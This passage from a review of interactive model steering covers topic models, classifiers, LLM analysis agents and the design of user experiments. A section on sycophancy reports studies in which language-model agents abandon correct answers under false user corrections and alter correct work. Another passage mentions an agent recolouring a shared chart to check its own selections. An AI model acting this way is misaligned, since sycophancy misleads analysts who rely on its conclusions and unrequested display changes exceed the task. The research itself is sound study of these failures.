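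A program can enforce a refinement by changing a prior or by adding a constraint. Suppose an analyst adds "insurance" to a topic about fires, and the program changes the prior by giving the word 100 imaginary occurrences in that topic. The program then has to assign a topic to "insurance" in a report on flooding, which has 30 words in the flood topic and one in the fire topic. The flood topic already contains 20 real occurrences of "insurance". If the topics are the same size and we ignore the small default priors, the fire topic scores 1 × 100 = 100 and the flood topic scores 30 × 20 = 600, so the program will probably choose the flood topic despite the analyst's change. A hard constraint would multiply the flood topic's score by zero, which no amount of data could overcome. A soft constraint would multiply it by a very small number instead.

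Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2019) built both kinds of system for *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?* Their constraints were soft, but they nearly ruled out unwanted assignments by multiplying their weight by one hundred-millionth.

| Refinement | Using priors | Using constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Add a word | Add enough imaginary occurrences to match the topic's top word | Penalise assigning the word to any other topic |
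| Remove a word | Cut the word's prior in the topic to almost zero | Penalise assigning the word to the topic |
| Remove a document | Cut the topic's prior in the document to almost zero | Penalise assigning the document's words to the topic |
| Split a topic | Give the chosen words a prior of 100 in the new topic | Penalise assigning the chosen words to any other topic |
| Merge two topics | Move all the words of one topic into the other | The same |

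For most of these refinements, the programs first clear the assignments that conflict with the request. Clearing "insurance" from the flood topic, for example, would have made the analyst's prior much more likely to take effect.

Whether a constraint or a prior follows the user more closely depends on what she wants. In one test, Kumar and colleagues added "injustice" to a topic about law, where it ranked 1,035th. The constraint raised it only to 631st. A constraint controls where existing occurrences go, and the word was so rare that assigning every occurrence to the topic could not bring it near the top. The prior ranked it first because it adds imaginary occurrences, which can make up for missing real ones. A large prior can therefore make a topic look as if it contains words that hardly occur.

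Kumar and colleagues also simulated users on 7,000 news articles. When a simulated user asked for a new topic built around randomly chosen words, the systems with priors included at least 98% of those words, while the system with constraints included 8%. Lower adherence to the user's request might be better when an analyst's idea is mistaken. Constraints also tended to produce more coherent topics on an automatic measure. Both kinds of system can change topics that the user did not touch.

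### What people ask to change

Most of these controls were designed around what an algorithm could easily accept. In *The Human Touch*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2017) started with the users instead. They showed 20 topics from *New York Times* articles to ten people with no experience of topic models and asked how they would improve each topic, without making them choose from a list. Across 173 topic assessments, the participants proposed 11 kinds of change.

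Lee and colleagues then built an interface for the most popular changes, and 90 crowdworkers used it to refine three topics each.

| Change | Times suggested in interviews | Average uses per topic by crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Add words | 57 | 2.1 |
| Remove words | 25 | 5.6 |
| Change word order | 16 | 3.5 |
| Remove documents | 15 | 5.5 |
| Merge words or connect them into phrases | 9 | 1.3 |
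| Split the topic | 9 | 0.9 |

Adding words was the most common suggestion in the interviews but came fourth in actual use. Removing a word took one click, while adding one meant thinking of it and typing it, and the crowdworkers were paid by the task. How often people use a control therefore partly reflects how easy it is to use.

The participants thought in terms of words and documents. Earlier systems often had users set "must-link" and "cannot-link" constraints, which specify whether two words belong together, but nobody in the interviews described a change that way. Some also expected a single edit to affect far more than the item they had picked. One man wanted to remove articles about a particular senator and assumed that this would also remove articles he had not seen, "like a Boolean search". In Kumar and colleagues' implementation, removing a document affects only that document.

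Other requests may not have needed a change to the model. About three-quarters of the crowdworkers' word merges replaced specific words with a general one, such as "ford" and "toyota" with "manufacturers". Lee and colleagues suggest that a user might want this only to make the list easier to read. The study could not test this, because the edits changed only the display, not the model. For the same reason, participants never had to deal with slow updates or unwelcome side effects.

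Crisan, Shang and Brochu (2023), in *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes*, gave people even more freedom. They recruited 20 people who worked with data, half of them with formal training in machine learning, and showed them a supposed classifier's genre predictions for 50 films. Some of the predictions were deliberately wrong or debatable. The films appeared in a table and three kinds of chart, built in presentation software, so participants could move, resize, recolour or annotate anything. A researcher acted as the model and updated the charts by hand.

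The participants produced 114 interactions, which Crisan and colleagues sorted into 43 combinations of what people wanted to change and how they changed it. Many requests went beyond correcting a label, and an ordinary classifier with one label per item cannot record most of them. Nearly all participants wanted to give some films more than one genre. One participant added a column of weights to show which films the model should prioritize. Others changed the model's probabilities, which Crisan and colleagues had not seen in earlier work on classification and clustering.

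Participants also wanted to express doubt, and nearly all of them treated some actions as more tentative than others. They resized a dot or faded its colour to give a hint, and moved it or typed over a value to make a firm correction. A program that records both as the same new label would lose this difference. The researcher playing the model could respond to it partly because participants explained their intentions aloud, but real software would rarely have those explanations.

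Two participants made no changes. One preferred to write code, and the other worried about imposing a personal view on the model, a concern that two more participants shared. The type of display also affected people's willingness to intervene. Many found the scatter chart hardest to reason about, and one pointed out that moving one film on it would change that film's distance from all the others. Another participant, who had adjusted the model's confidence by resizing a dot, said "don't ever change the numbers" and refused to edit the same value in the table.

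## How do analysts steer language-model agents that do the analysis?

The models described so far sort or arrange the material, and the analyst does most of the reasoning. An agent built on a language model can take over much of the reasoning too. Given the 400 news reports and the question of who is behind the warehouse fires, the agent plans an analysis, writes code for the first step, runs it, reads the output and chooses the next step. It also draws the charts and writes up the result. The analyst follows its progress and steps in when she thinks it is going wrong.

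### What a correction changes

Dropping one report onto another can change a model's weights, and relabelling a report changes the model's training examples. Correcting an agent usually leaves the language model's weights unchanged and changes only its context, which is the text it works from, such as its instructions, its plan or the record of the session so far.

A small change to an agent's context can affect every later step of its analysis. Suppose the agent plans to count the fires at each company, chart the counts and then read every report about the company with the most. It finds five fires at a supermarket chain, four at a haulage firm and three at a company called Norwell Storage, so it starts reading about the supermarket chain. The analyst believes that the haulage firm owns Norwell. If she adds this to the plan, the haulage firm's count rises to seven and the agent reads about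 that firm instead. If she is wrong about the ownership, the agent reads about the wrong company and writes an equally fluent report.

If the analyst mentions Norwell after the agent has drawn the chart, the agent has to recount, or the old numbers will stay in its context. The correction may also last only for the session. Unless the program saved it, the agent will treat Norwell as a separate company again next week.

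An analyst can give a reason in words, which she can't do by dragging a report, but her words can be ambiguous. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews 48 papers and describes several ways of handling this ambiguity. ChartGPT turns one request into several charts, each based on a different interpretation, and lets the user edit the steps behind them. WaitGPT draws the agent's code as a flow diagram that the user can change. Users of a third system, InterChat, tended to use words while they were unsure what they wanted and to select things directly once they knew.

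### Redirecting a long analysis with AdaLens

Chat works less well when an analysis runs for a long time and splits into several lines of enquiry. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets analysts follow and redirect such an analysis while it runs. One language model, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns tasks to several workers, which run in parallel. Each worker writes and runs code, then summarises its findings, and the orchestrator uses the summaries to plan the next round. Liu and colleagues used a larger Gemini 3.1 model for the orchestrator and a smaller one for the workers.

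The analyst sees the analysis as a storyline that grows from left to right. Each task appears as a card, which becomes a summary when the worker finishes. Each symbol on the card stands for a finding, with larger symbols for findings that the program rates as more important. A line for each data column runs through the storyline and into the findings that use it, so the analyst can see which columns the agent keeps using. Clicking a finding opens the code, charts and output behind it.

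She can step in at two levels. Three of the actions influence what the orchestrator plans next, and the others control individual tasks.

| Action | What it does | What happens to work under way |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Puts more effort into a finding or column | Running tasks continue; later plans change |
| Ignore | Avoids a finding or column unless the main question requires it | Running tasks continue; later plans change |
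| Elaborate | Requests a deeper explanation of one finding | Later plans change |
| Create | Adds a task that the analyst has written | The new task joins the current batch or the next one |
| Pause, Launch | Suspends a task; starts or resumes it | The program keeps the task's progress |
| Modify | Rewrites a paused task | The task waits for the analyst to relaunch it |
| Terminate | Stops a task for good | A running task first finishes its current operation |

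The Focus, Ignore and Elaborate buttons send the orchestrator a written instruction. When one analyst told AdaLens to ignore two columns, the program sent the message "Deprioritize future analysis of dataset columns ball_zone and ball_z." The columns then disappeared from later rounds. None of the actions is designed to retract a finished finding. An analyst can tell the program to ignore a wrong summary, but this only discourages further work on the subject and doesn't mark the finding as false.

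Liu and colleagues first tried AdaLens with two outside analysts, for about an hour each. One wanted to know what determined "hot_degree", an unexplained score in a Twitter dataset. The orchestrator proposed two tasks. The analyst stopped the one on categorical and true-or-false variables and ran the one on numerical variables, which linked the score to an account's numbers of posts, media items and followers. He then created a task to model the score from those three columns, and the resulting formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the score. This close fit doesn't prove that the score was calculated that way, and the task he stopped might have suggested another explanation.

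The other analyst explored tracking data from one basketball game. He used Focus on a finding about blocked shots between Andrew Bogut and LeBron James, and every task in the next round was about those two players. He then used Elaborate on a finding that these blocks were more common in the first period than in the third. Elaborate directs the agent to look for mechanisms and root causes, which makes sense only if there is something to explain. Two players are unlikely to block each other's shots many times in one game, so the difference could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues describe the agent's explanation as a more detailed account of the pattern, but they don't report testing whether it was true.

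Liu and colleagues also ran a user study with 12 students, who spent 15 minutes on set tasks and 10 minutes exploring freely. The students gave AdaLens an average of 87.08 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, which is a very high score. Nine completed the set tasks from the written instructions alone, and the other three needed extra help. In the free session, nine used Focus or Elaborate without prompting, and five of them edited the instruction before sending it. All 12 thought AdaLens would suit long analyses better than chat alone, but nobody used a chat-only version in the study, so they were comparing AdaLens with their memories of other tools. The researchers did not score whether the students' conclusions were correct, so the study supports claims about ease of use but not about better analysis.

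### Sharing control with HiLSVA

*HiLSVA* (Ai, Do and Wang, 2026) gives the analyst more ways to take over. The system is for scientific visualization, the drawing of physical data such as a CT scan or the winds in a storm, and it operates ParaView, a widely used program in the field. GPT-5.2 plans the steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs the agents that carry them out.

The analyst sees a chat window, a list of steps and the live ParaView display. The system first writes a plan, and she can reorder, rewrite, add or remove steps before approving it. The system then needs her approval for risky actions, such as running code it has written. She can also take over ParaView with the mouse and then hand control back. In one demonstration, a user adjusted a scan of a foot by hand until the toe bones showed clearly, which was easier than describing the right settings in words. The system can also ask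 her questions when its estimate of its confidence is low.

HiLSVA treats finished work very differently from AdaLens. It saves the state of ParaView after every step, so the analyst can return to an earlier step, change the rest of the plan and continue from there. This makes mistakes easy to undo, as long as the analyst notices them. In a demonstration with a simulated tornado, the system tried three ways of drawing the airflow. The user preferred the second and restored it with one click.

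Corrections can also outlast the session. HiLSVA stores the user's feedback as written notes and retrieves the relevant ones before later steps. For example, it reused a colour scheme from a user's earlier work. The system adapts by adding notes, without changing the language models themselves.

Ai and colleagues tested HiLSVA with three visualization experts, four scientists from other fields and five novices. Each of the 12 used three modes, one for each of the first three tasks. Average times rose with the amount of human involvement:

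- **Full autonomy**, with very little intervention: 9.83 minutes
- **Half autonomy**, where participants could give guidance: 11.67 minutes
- **Mixed initiative**, which added stored notes and questions from the system: 13.50 minutes

The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.078), although a study this small would detect only large effects.

This study did test whether participants understood the finished visualizations, and they answered an average of 11.75 out of 12 questions correctly. Three novices missed one question each, and everyone else had a perfect score. The abstract says that mixed-initiative interaction "improves task completion", but all the participants completed the tasks, and Ai and colleagues do not break down the answers by mode. Scores this close to the maximum also left almost no room for steering to improve them.

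For a fourth task, participants chose their own mode, and seven of the 12 chose full autonomy: two of the five novices and five of the seven experts and scientists. This doesn't match Ai and colleagues' suggestion that novices may prefer more autonomy because they lack the expertise to guide the work. The choices fit another of their explanations, that people hand over tasks they expect the agent to do well, but the numbers are too small to settle the matter.

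### What the agent can read from the display

An analyst often corrects what she sees, with remarks such as "these two dots belong together", but the agent may not see the same thing. Brossier and colleagues conclude that language models handle clearly labelled tables well but spatial layout poorly, which makes them essentially "blind" to a visualization. In VOICE, a system for exploring molecules, for example, users can't ask "what is the red spot?" because the model has too little information about the colours on the screen. Most of the systems they reviewed used models that are now old.

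In *VACP*, Stähle, Gyarmati and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models on this problem, two of which were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave agents 15 short tasks on five interactive displays, such as finding a particular country on a bubble chart or comparing values on a flight map, and scored every answer against the data. When the agents worked from screenshots and the web page's code, the models solved between 28% and 73% of the tasks.

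Many charts reach the browser as a single image with no readable data, so the page's code often didn't help and the agents had to estimate values from pixels. One counted the pixels of each colour to estimate how common each kind of weather was. Others gave up after failing to select the right points. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 couldn't reliably select lines on a chart, it recoloured them to check which ones it had selected. On a shared screen, this would also change the analyst's view.

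The Visual Analytics Context Protocol (VACP) instead gives the agent a structured description of what each chart shows, what is currently selected and which actions are available. The agent can request exact values and make selections by sending commands rather than imitating a mouse. With VACP and no screenshots, agents solved 97% of the tasks, compared with 89% with a simpler set of tools made for each display. Seven people solved about 86% in an earlier check of the tasks, but this is only a rough comparison because Stähle and colleagues revised some ambiguous wording before testing the agents.

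An agent can have exact values and still misinterpret them. GPT-5.2 missed an unusual data point because it applied only one statistical definition of an outlier. Stähle and colleagues also acknowledge that a structured description often loses clusters and other patterns that people see at a glance. On the map of news reports, an agent could retrieve the position of every dot and still miss the gap between two groups that made the analyst suspicious.

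The tasks had known answers and the agents worked alone, so the study measured how well they read displays but not how well they respond to correction. Still, it suggests that steering tools should send the agent what the analyst is pointing at, so the agent doesn't have to find it in a picture. InterChat sends the analyst's mouse selection along with her words, and AdaLens attaches the text of the finding she clicked on.

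### When the agent accepts a wrong correction

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of good judgement. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim that the model would otherwise identify as false, because the user appears to support it. A classifier can also learn from a wrong label, but it lacks the general knowledge that might lead it to reject the label. A language model may have that knowledge and still accept a wrong correction, then write a persuasive justification for it. Brossier and colleagues list sycophancy among the risks of using language models for sensemaking.

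Accepting a correction isn't always sycophantic, because the analyst may have information that the agent lacks. Suppose the agent estimates an 80% chance that a fire was arson, and the analyst says it was an accident. If she is right about such things nine times in ten, the chance of arson falls to about 31%, and the agent should change its answer. If she is right only six times in ten, the chance is still about 73%, and the agent should keep its answer. A test that counts how often a model changes its answer would score a change the same way in both cases. *BASIL* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier tests, and adds that measuring accuracy requires a known answer and catches only the changes that turn out to be wrong.

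Some tests therefore challenge the model both when its answer is right and when it is wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates "regressive" sycophancy, when a model abandons a correct answer, from "progressive" sycophancy, when it abandons a wrong answer for the right one. The challenges include made-up evidence in both cases, so a model may reach the right answer for a bad reason.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on exercises with known answers and found that every model did worse when the user suggested a wrong answer. The researchers tried three kinds of justification for the wrong answer, and the most damaging by far was a mistake that another model had made on the same exercise. This is worrying for data analysis, because an experienced analyst who is wrong will usually have a plausible reason. However, a model might accept a plausible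 argument because of the argument itself, without giving the user's view any special weight.

These were exercises, but an analyst's correction can also lead an agent to change code, files and charts. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) comes closer to this situation. Its benchmark, CAVE-BENCH, tests how agents respond to false accusations of error and scores what they do next, including any damage they leave in the workspace. An agent that politely agrees with the analyst but leaves a correct count alone does less harm than one that changes the count.

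Unlike in a quiz, an agent analyzing data can check some corrections against the data. If the analyst insists that most of the fires happened in March, the agent can count them before it accepts the correction. But it can't check her claim about who owns Norwell if none of the reports mention the owner. A sensible agent would then record the ownership as her assumption and show the count with and without it.

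A wrong correction does more harm when the system saves and reuses it. HiLSVA ranks its stored notes by multiplying their scores for validity, similarity to the current step, confidence and recency. Notes based on human feedback always get the maximum confidence score of 1, while the system assigns confidence scores to its own notes. A user's mistaken note will therefore rank above a correct note that the system scored 0.6 for confidence if their other scores are equal. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that HiLSVA depends on the quality of its users' feedback, but their study did not test what happens when that feedback is wrong.

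## Does steering lead analysts to better conclusions?

Correcting a map takes time that an analyst could spend reading. That time may be well spent if the new map shows her evidence she would have missed, or if correcting it helps her think about how the evidence fits together. To find out, researchers need to compare people who can steer a model with people who can't, and check whose conclusions were right. The main studies of ForceSPIRE, StarSPIRE and narrative maps each did part of this.

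### The narrative-map experiment

For their study of the 2021 Cuban protests, Keith-Norambuena and colleagues recruited 36 students, mostly in computer science, and kept 33 after some dropped out or failed attention checks. On average, the students rated their familiarity with the protests at 1.5 out of 5. After 15 minutes of training on a different set of articles, each student had an hour to explore 160 news articles from across the political spectrum and write a report on the causes and effects of the protests.

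The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three tools:

- **A timeline** with a search function.
- **A plain narrative map**, with settings for the map's size, its range of topics and its preference for linking events close together in time.
- **A steerable map**, which also let students edit the links, articles and clusters directly.

Both maps relied on small models. Students thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers counted the insights that each one reached.

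| | Timeline | Plain map | Steerable map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| High-level insights (average) | 13.5 | 16.9 | 19.7 |
| Detailed insights (average) | 40.5 | 51.6 | 63.6 |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.31 | 4.80 |
| Ease of use, out of 5 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 3.60 |

Students with the steerable map reached more high-level insights than those with the timeline (p = 0.00078). If the two tools were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear in fewer than one experiment in a thousand. But the timeline is neither a map nor steerable, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of steering. Only the comparison with the plain map does that, and the difference there was not significant (p = 0.139); chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The difference in detailed insights was also not significant (p = 0.106).

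The experiment therefore doesn't show whether steering produced the extra insights. The gap of 2.8 high-level insights is 0.88 times the standard deviation, which measures how much individual students varied. Researchers call this ratio d and usually consider values above 0.8 large.

Students with the plain map could also change its settings, which made the program compute a new map. The comparison therefore shows what direct corrections added to this cruder control. Students with the steerable map varied the settings less but generated about as many maps. Keith-Norambuena and colleagues suggest that corrections replaced some adjustments to the settings. They also acknowledge that the extra controls may have left students with less attention for the settings, and they did not measure mental effort.

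The timeline's search order may also have put it at a disadvantage. Search results listed recent events first, and students concentrated on the first pages, so they read more about later events. Students with either map read fairly evenly across the whole period. A timeline with a different search order might have done better, particularly on a task that asked about causes.

### What an insight count measures

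The high-level score is the number of topics the students touched on. Keith-Norambuena and colleagues sorted the insights into 26 topics, including the economic crisis, government censorship and bias in the news. On average, students with the steerable map covered about 76% of them, compared with 65% for the plain map and 52% for the timeline.

Broad coverage is valuable in an open-ended investigation, but it doesn't show that an analyst's conclusions are correct. A student who misunderstood how the economic crisis contributed to the protests could earn the same point for that topic as one who explained it correctly. Suppose one analyst reports 20 insights, eight of them false, and another reports 14, one of them false. The first has the higher count but only 12 true insights, compared with the second's 13.

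The steerable map also gave students another way to score. Keith-Norambuena and colleagues counted insights that students said or wrote, but also insights implied by their actions, such as removing articles from a biased source or creating a cluster on a topic. Students with the timeline or the plain map couldn't do either. The researchers recognised this problem and repeated the analysis without the implied insights. The steerable map still came out ahead of the timeline, but the evidence was weaker, with p rising from 0.00078 to 0.028 for high-level insights and from 0.0018 to 0.022 for detailed ones. They don't report the same check against the plain map, where the original difference was not significant.

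The first author coded all the insights, developing the categories as he went. Experts among his co-authors reviewed the categories and flagged questionable decisions, but the team did not formally test whether a second coder would reach the same counts. A coder working from interaction logs can also see which tool a participant used, and he had helped to design the steering method. He could have favoured it unintentionally in borderline cases.

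Counting insights is still useful because a test with set questions measures only whether people find what the researchers thought to ask about, and analysts often work without a set question. The counts would be more informative if someone also checked the insights. Keith-Norambuena and colleagues have published the articles and the anonymised insights, so other researchers could still check how many of the insights the articles support.

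### How the students used the controls

Keith-Norambuena and colleagues distinguish corrective steering, which removes or changes something that seems wrong or irrelevant, from additive steering, which adds something new, such as a link or a cluster. Before exploring, some students created clusters for the topics they expected to need, and they reported that this helped them organise their thinking. Others combined the two approaches and refined the map a little at a time, or tried one set of clusters, reset the map and tried another. Some used every control just to see what the system could do, so not all of the steering served the analysis.

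One corrective strategy was to remove articles from sources that the students considered unreliable or sensational. This could improve a student's conclusion if the student judged the source correctly. But most of these students knew little about the protests, and removing an outlet's articles also removes any facts that only that outlet reported. Counting insights doesn't show whether a removal helped or hurt the conclusion, especially if the coder treats the removal itself as evidence of an insight about bias.

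Some students with the plain map also tried to correct the model, even though they lacked the controls for it and had only the settings to work with.

### Studies with a known answer

For his 2012 dissertation, Endert studied ForceSPIRE using a puzzle with a known solution. Six computer science graduate students had up to 90 minutes to investigate 111 fictional intelligence reports that contained a terrorist plot. All six found the plot, with varying amounts of supporting detail. The study had no comparison group, so the students might have done equally well with a map that never changed.

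Endert examined how well the model matched the students' thinking, but did not grade their conclusions in detail. He asked each student for the five most important keywords and compared them with the five that ForceSPIRE had weighted most heavily. Of the 30 keywords the students named, 14 matched, with individual students having between zero and four matches. Counting only exact matches probably understates the agreement, since the student with no matches had named "Caribbean" while ForceSPIRE had given a high weight to "Nassau", which is in the Bahamas.

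This measure can't show whether steering led anyone to a better answer. A student with a mistaken theory would also search for and highlight its keywords, and ForceSPIRE would raise those keywords' weights in the same way. In *Semantic Interaction for Sensemaking*, Endert, Fiaux and North (2012) therefore claim only that the keyword weights in the user study captured the users' reasoning and that the program helped users build a map that reflected it.

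The dissertation gives a good example of how steering could help. One student gathered documents about Chicago in one place and documents about Russia and weapons in another. As the weights changed, some documents settled between the two groups. These documents connected the two topics and proved important to the plot.

Another student's experience shows how the same process could go wrong. He made a pile of documents he considered junk, and ForceSPIRE began moving similar documents towards it. He opened a few and found that some were relevant. If he hadn't checked, he would have left those documents in the junk pile.

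In their 2014 demonstration of StarSPIRE, Bradel and colleagues compared a user's conclusions with the known answer to a wildlife crime puzzle. The user correctly identified four of the five subplots after opening 47 of about 1,500 documents. Of the 26 documents relevant to the solution, 18 had appeared on her screen, six through her searches and 12 through other actions, such as highlighting.

| How the documents reached the screen | Documents added | Relevant documents | Share relevant |
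|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 45 | 6 | 13% |
| Highlights, notes and other actions | 100 | 12 | 12% |

Steering brought in twice as many relevant documents mainly because it brought in more than twice as many documents in total. The demonstration can't show whether the user would have found the same 12 documents by searching if StarSPIRE hadn't suggested them.

*Multi-Model Semantic Interaction for Scalable Text Analytics* (Bradel, 2015) reports a later, more informative experiment. It compared people who could retrieve documents only by searching with people who could also retrieve them through other actions. The extra option made no difference to the quality of the foraging. When people had both options, only 18% of the relevant documents came from actions other than searching, compared with two-thirds in the demonstration.

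This null result matters because finding documents was the main purpose of the extra retrieval. People with both options did synthesise more information and record more hypotheses. Recording more hypotheses could help an analyst avoid settling on her first idea, but it doesn't make any of them correct.

Bradel and colleagues planned to let both groups steer the layout, but only one group steer the retrieval as well. If they followed that plan, their experiment showed what steered retrieval adds to a layout that people can already steer, rather than how steering compares with no steering.

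### A test that could answer the question

The narrative-map experiment compared different versions of a tool but had no answer key, while the ForceSPIRE study and the StarSPIRE demonstration had an answer key but used only one version of the tool. A better experiment would need both an answer key and three versions of the tool.

Two versions are not enough, because working controls do more than change the model. They also give the analyst a way to arrange her ideas. If she groups all the reports about the haulage firm, she may notice a connection while she does it, even if the program ignores the grouping. Participants would therefore use one of these versions:

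- **Fixed model.** Participants can read, search and zoom, but nothing they do changes the model. The researchers lock the settings too.
- **Sham controls.** Participants can move, group and remove reports. The display responds, but the model stays the same.
- **Working controls.** The controls look the same as the sham ones, and the model changes in response.

Comparing results with the working and sham controls would show the effect of changing the model. Comparing results with the sham controls and the fixed model would show the effect of arranging the evidence and believing that the program responds.

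ForceSPIRE would be fairly easy to adapt, because a plain drag already changes only the layout. In the sham version, dropping one document onto another could also change only the layout. A narrative map would be harder to adapt, because an analyst would notice if an article she had removed came back. The program would have to hide that article and leave the other articles and links unchanged. At the end, the researchers should ask participants whether they suspected anything, and then explain the deception.

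All three groups would have the same training and investigate the same fictional reports. The researchers would plant the answer in the reports, so no participant could know it in advance and the researchers could say for certain which conclusions were true. The reports should also contain a tempting false lead, to test whether steering helps people abandon a wrong idea or makes them more attached to it. The puzzle has to be hard, or near-perfect scores could hide any difference between the versions, as they may have in the HiLSVA study.

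The researchers would then score three outcomes separately:

| Outcome | How to score it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Take the 20 reports that the model places closest to the one that opens the case, and count how many belong to the plot | 12 of 20 |
| Conclusion | Give a point for each correct claim and subtract one for each false claim | 7 correct and 2 false: 5 points |
| Calibration | Ask the participant how many of those 20 reports belong to the plot, and compare her answer with the true number | She expects 16: 20 percentage points too high |

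At least two people should score the conclusions, without knowing which version each participant used.

Suppose the average conclusion scores were 5.0 with the fixed model, 6.5 with the sham controls and 6.7 with the working ones. Most of the benefit would then come from arranging the evidence, which designers could let analysts do without steering a model. If the sham controls had instead scored 5.0, the benefit would come from the changes to the model. If the working controls improved the model's score but the conclusions stayed at 5.0, analysts would be failing to use the better model.

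Average results could hide differences between tasks. Steering might help an analyst find a link between two people but not help her put events in order. Dowling (2020), in *Semantic Interaction for Symmetrical Analysis and Automated Foraging of Documents and Terms*, used measures of accuracy and time to learn which tasks benefit from a display that shows items and their attributes side by side. An experiment on steering could similarly report results by task.

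### How many people would it take?

Keith-Norambuena and colleagues estimate that about 20 people per group would be enough to detect the difference they observed between the two maps. By this they mean an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the true difference is as large as the observed one. A common rule of thumb gives almost the same answer:

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

With d = 0.88, the rule gives about 21 people per group. But the rule is for a single comparison between two groups, and the experiment had three groups. The researchers used a stricter test that accounts for the additional comparisons, which would require about 28 people per group.

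The larger problem is that 0.88 is itself a very uncertain estimate. With only 10 people in one group and 13 in the other, a rough 95% range for the true effect runs from almost zero to about 1.7. The number of people needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller:

| True effect (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.88 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.4 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 178 |

Keith-Norambuena and colleagues argue from the large effect sizes that their result wasn't significant because the sample was too small, not because the effect was small. This puts too much weight on the effect sizes, since a small sample also makes those estimates unreliable. If the true effect size of the steering controls were 0.4, about one in eight experiments of this size would still produce an estimate of 0.88 or more.

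Estimates from small experiments also tend to be too high when people choose which results to follow up. In an ordinary comparison of 10 people with 13, a difference has to reach about 0.87 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.4, every significant result in the expected direction would be more than double the true effect, and such results would average about 1.1. The difference between the two maps wasn't significant, so it wasn't selected for significance. But researchers are more likely to plan a second experiment after seeing an effect of 0.88 than 0.1, which favours overestimates in a similar way.

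If researchers plan an experiment around an inflated estimate of steering's effect, they may test too few people and wrongly conclude that steering doesn't help. With 20 people per group and a true effect of 0.4, for example, they would have less than a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference.

The three-version experiment would probably need even more people, because the sham controls would provide some of the same benefits as the working ones. It would be safer to base the number of participants on the smallest improvement worth having, such as one more correct claim per analyst. At 100 per group, the experiment would need 300 people for an hour or more each. Having each person solve two puzzles with different versions would reduce that number, since researchers could compare each person's results with the two versions. But someone who has just used the working controls is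 more likely to notice that the sham ones do nothing.

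## When does correction make the model more accurate?

A correction should make a model more accurate when it supplies correct information that the training data lack and that the model can use. If the analyst has labelled only ten of her 400 news reports, the word "paraffin" may appear in none of those ten, so telling the classifier that the word suggests arson gives it new information. Once she has labelled 300, the classifier has probably learned this from the examples. In the AnchorViz experiment, the classifier could not use most of the corrections to misclassified cooking pages. Those pages stayed misclassified even after the researchers supplied the right labels, because the classifier had no features that distinguished them.

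### Suggesting words to a classifier

*End-User Feature Labeling* (Das, Moore and colleagues, 2013) tested feature feedback with 43 people who had no background in machine learning. Each participant had 12 minutes to read 24 messages from four online discussion groups, on computers, things for sale, medicine and space. The messages were already labelled by topic. Participants highlighted any text they thought would help a program recognise the topic, and made an average of 32 suggestions each, about eight per topic.

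The researchers then trained several small classifiers with and without these suggestions. Participants never saw a prediction, so the experiment measured how much their suggestions helped the classifiers, not how well people correct mistakes they can see.

For comparison, a program produced an ideal word list by finding the words that best separated the topics across all 2,750 labelled messages. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the four topics. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of the messages on a topic and includes few others.

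| Classifier | No suggestions | Ten ideal words per topic |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.635 | 0.749 |
| Locally weighted logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.777 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.643 | 0.817 |

Real suggestions also improved all three classifiers, but less than ideal words did, with some scores about 10% lower for the same number of words. Naive Bayes, which again did best, treats a suggested word as if it had occurred extra times in its topic, much like the topic models that use priors.

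Das and colleagues designed the logistic regression for this purpose. It trains a new model for every message it classifies and gives more weight to the training messages most similar to that message. A user's suggestions change which training messages count as similar. Suppose a user has linked "shuttle" to space and "sale" to things for sale, and a new message contains both words, with values of 0.3 for "shuttle" and 0.1 for "sale". For each topic, the program adds the values of the words linked to it and subtracts a third of the values of the words linked to the other three topics. Space scores 0.3 − 0.1/3, or about 0.27. Things for sale scores 0.1 − 0.3/3 = 0, and the other two topics each score about −0.13. Training messages about space therefore gain the most weight.

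About 40% of the suggestions were features the classifiers didn't have, such as phrases, pairs of separate words, and "for sale" combined with a dollar sign. Including them raised the scores slightly. Without them, the support vector machine no longer did significantly better than it did with no suggestions.

People tended to choose words related to the topic in meaning, which were not always the best clues. The top word on the ideal list for medicine was "writes", which nobody suggested. But the program built that list from thousands of labels that no user would have at the start, so it is a demanding standard. A word like "writes" may also be a good clue only in this collection, in which case the human suggestions would carry over better to messages from elsewhere.

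Suggestions were riskier with methods that also learned from unlabelled messages. One support vector machine used the suggestions to guess labels for those messages, then trained on its guesses. With real suggestions, it did worse than an ordinary support vector machine that ignored the suggestions. Generalised expectation did worse still. It learned only from the suggestions, not from the 24 labelled messages, so it had nothing to offset a poor suggestion. An extended version of the logistic regression did better with the unlabelled messages than without them, so the extra data alone does not explain the other methods' poor results.

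The averages also hide differences between people. *End-User Feature Labeling* (Wong, Oberst and colleagues, 2011), an earlier report on the same experiment, plots the change in score for each participant. Some people's suggestions made the classifier less accurate, and the largest losses were with the support vector machine.

Even imperfect suggestions may be worth collecting because they take little time. Das and colleagues cite Raghavan and colleagues, who found that people labelled a word in about a fifth of the time they took to label a document. The benefit was greatest when the training set was small, as one would expect if suggestions mainly fill gaps in the data.

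### When extra labels do better than reasons

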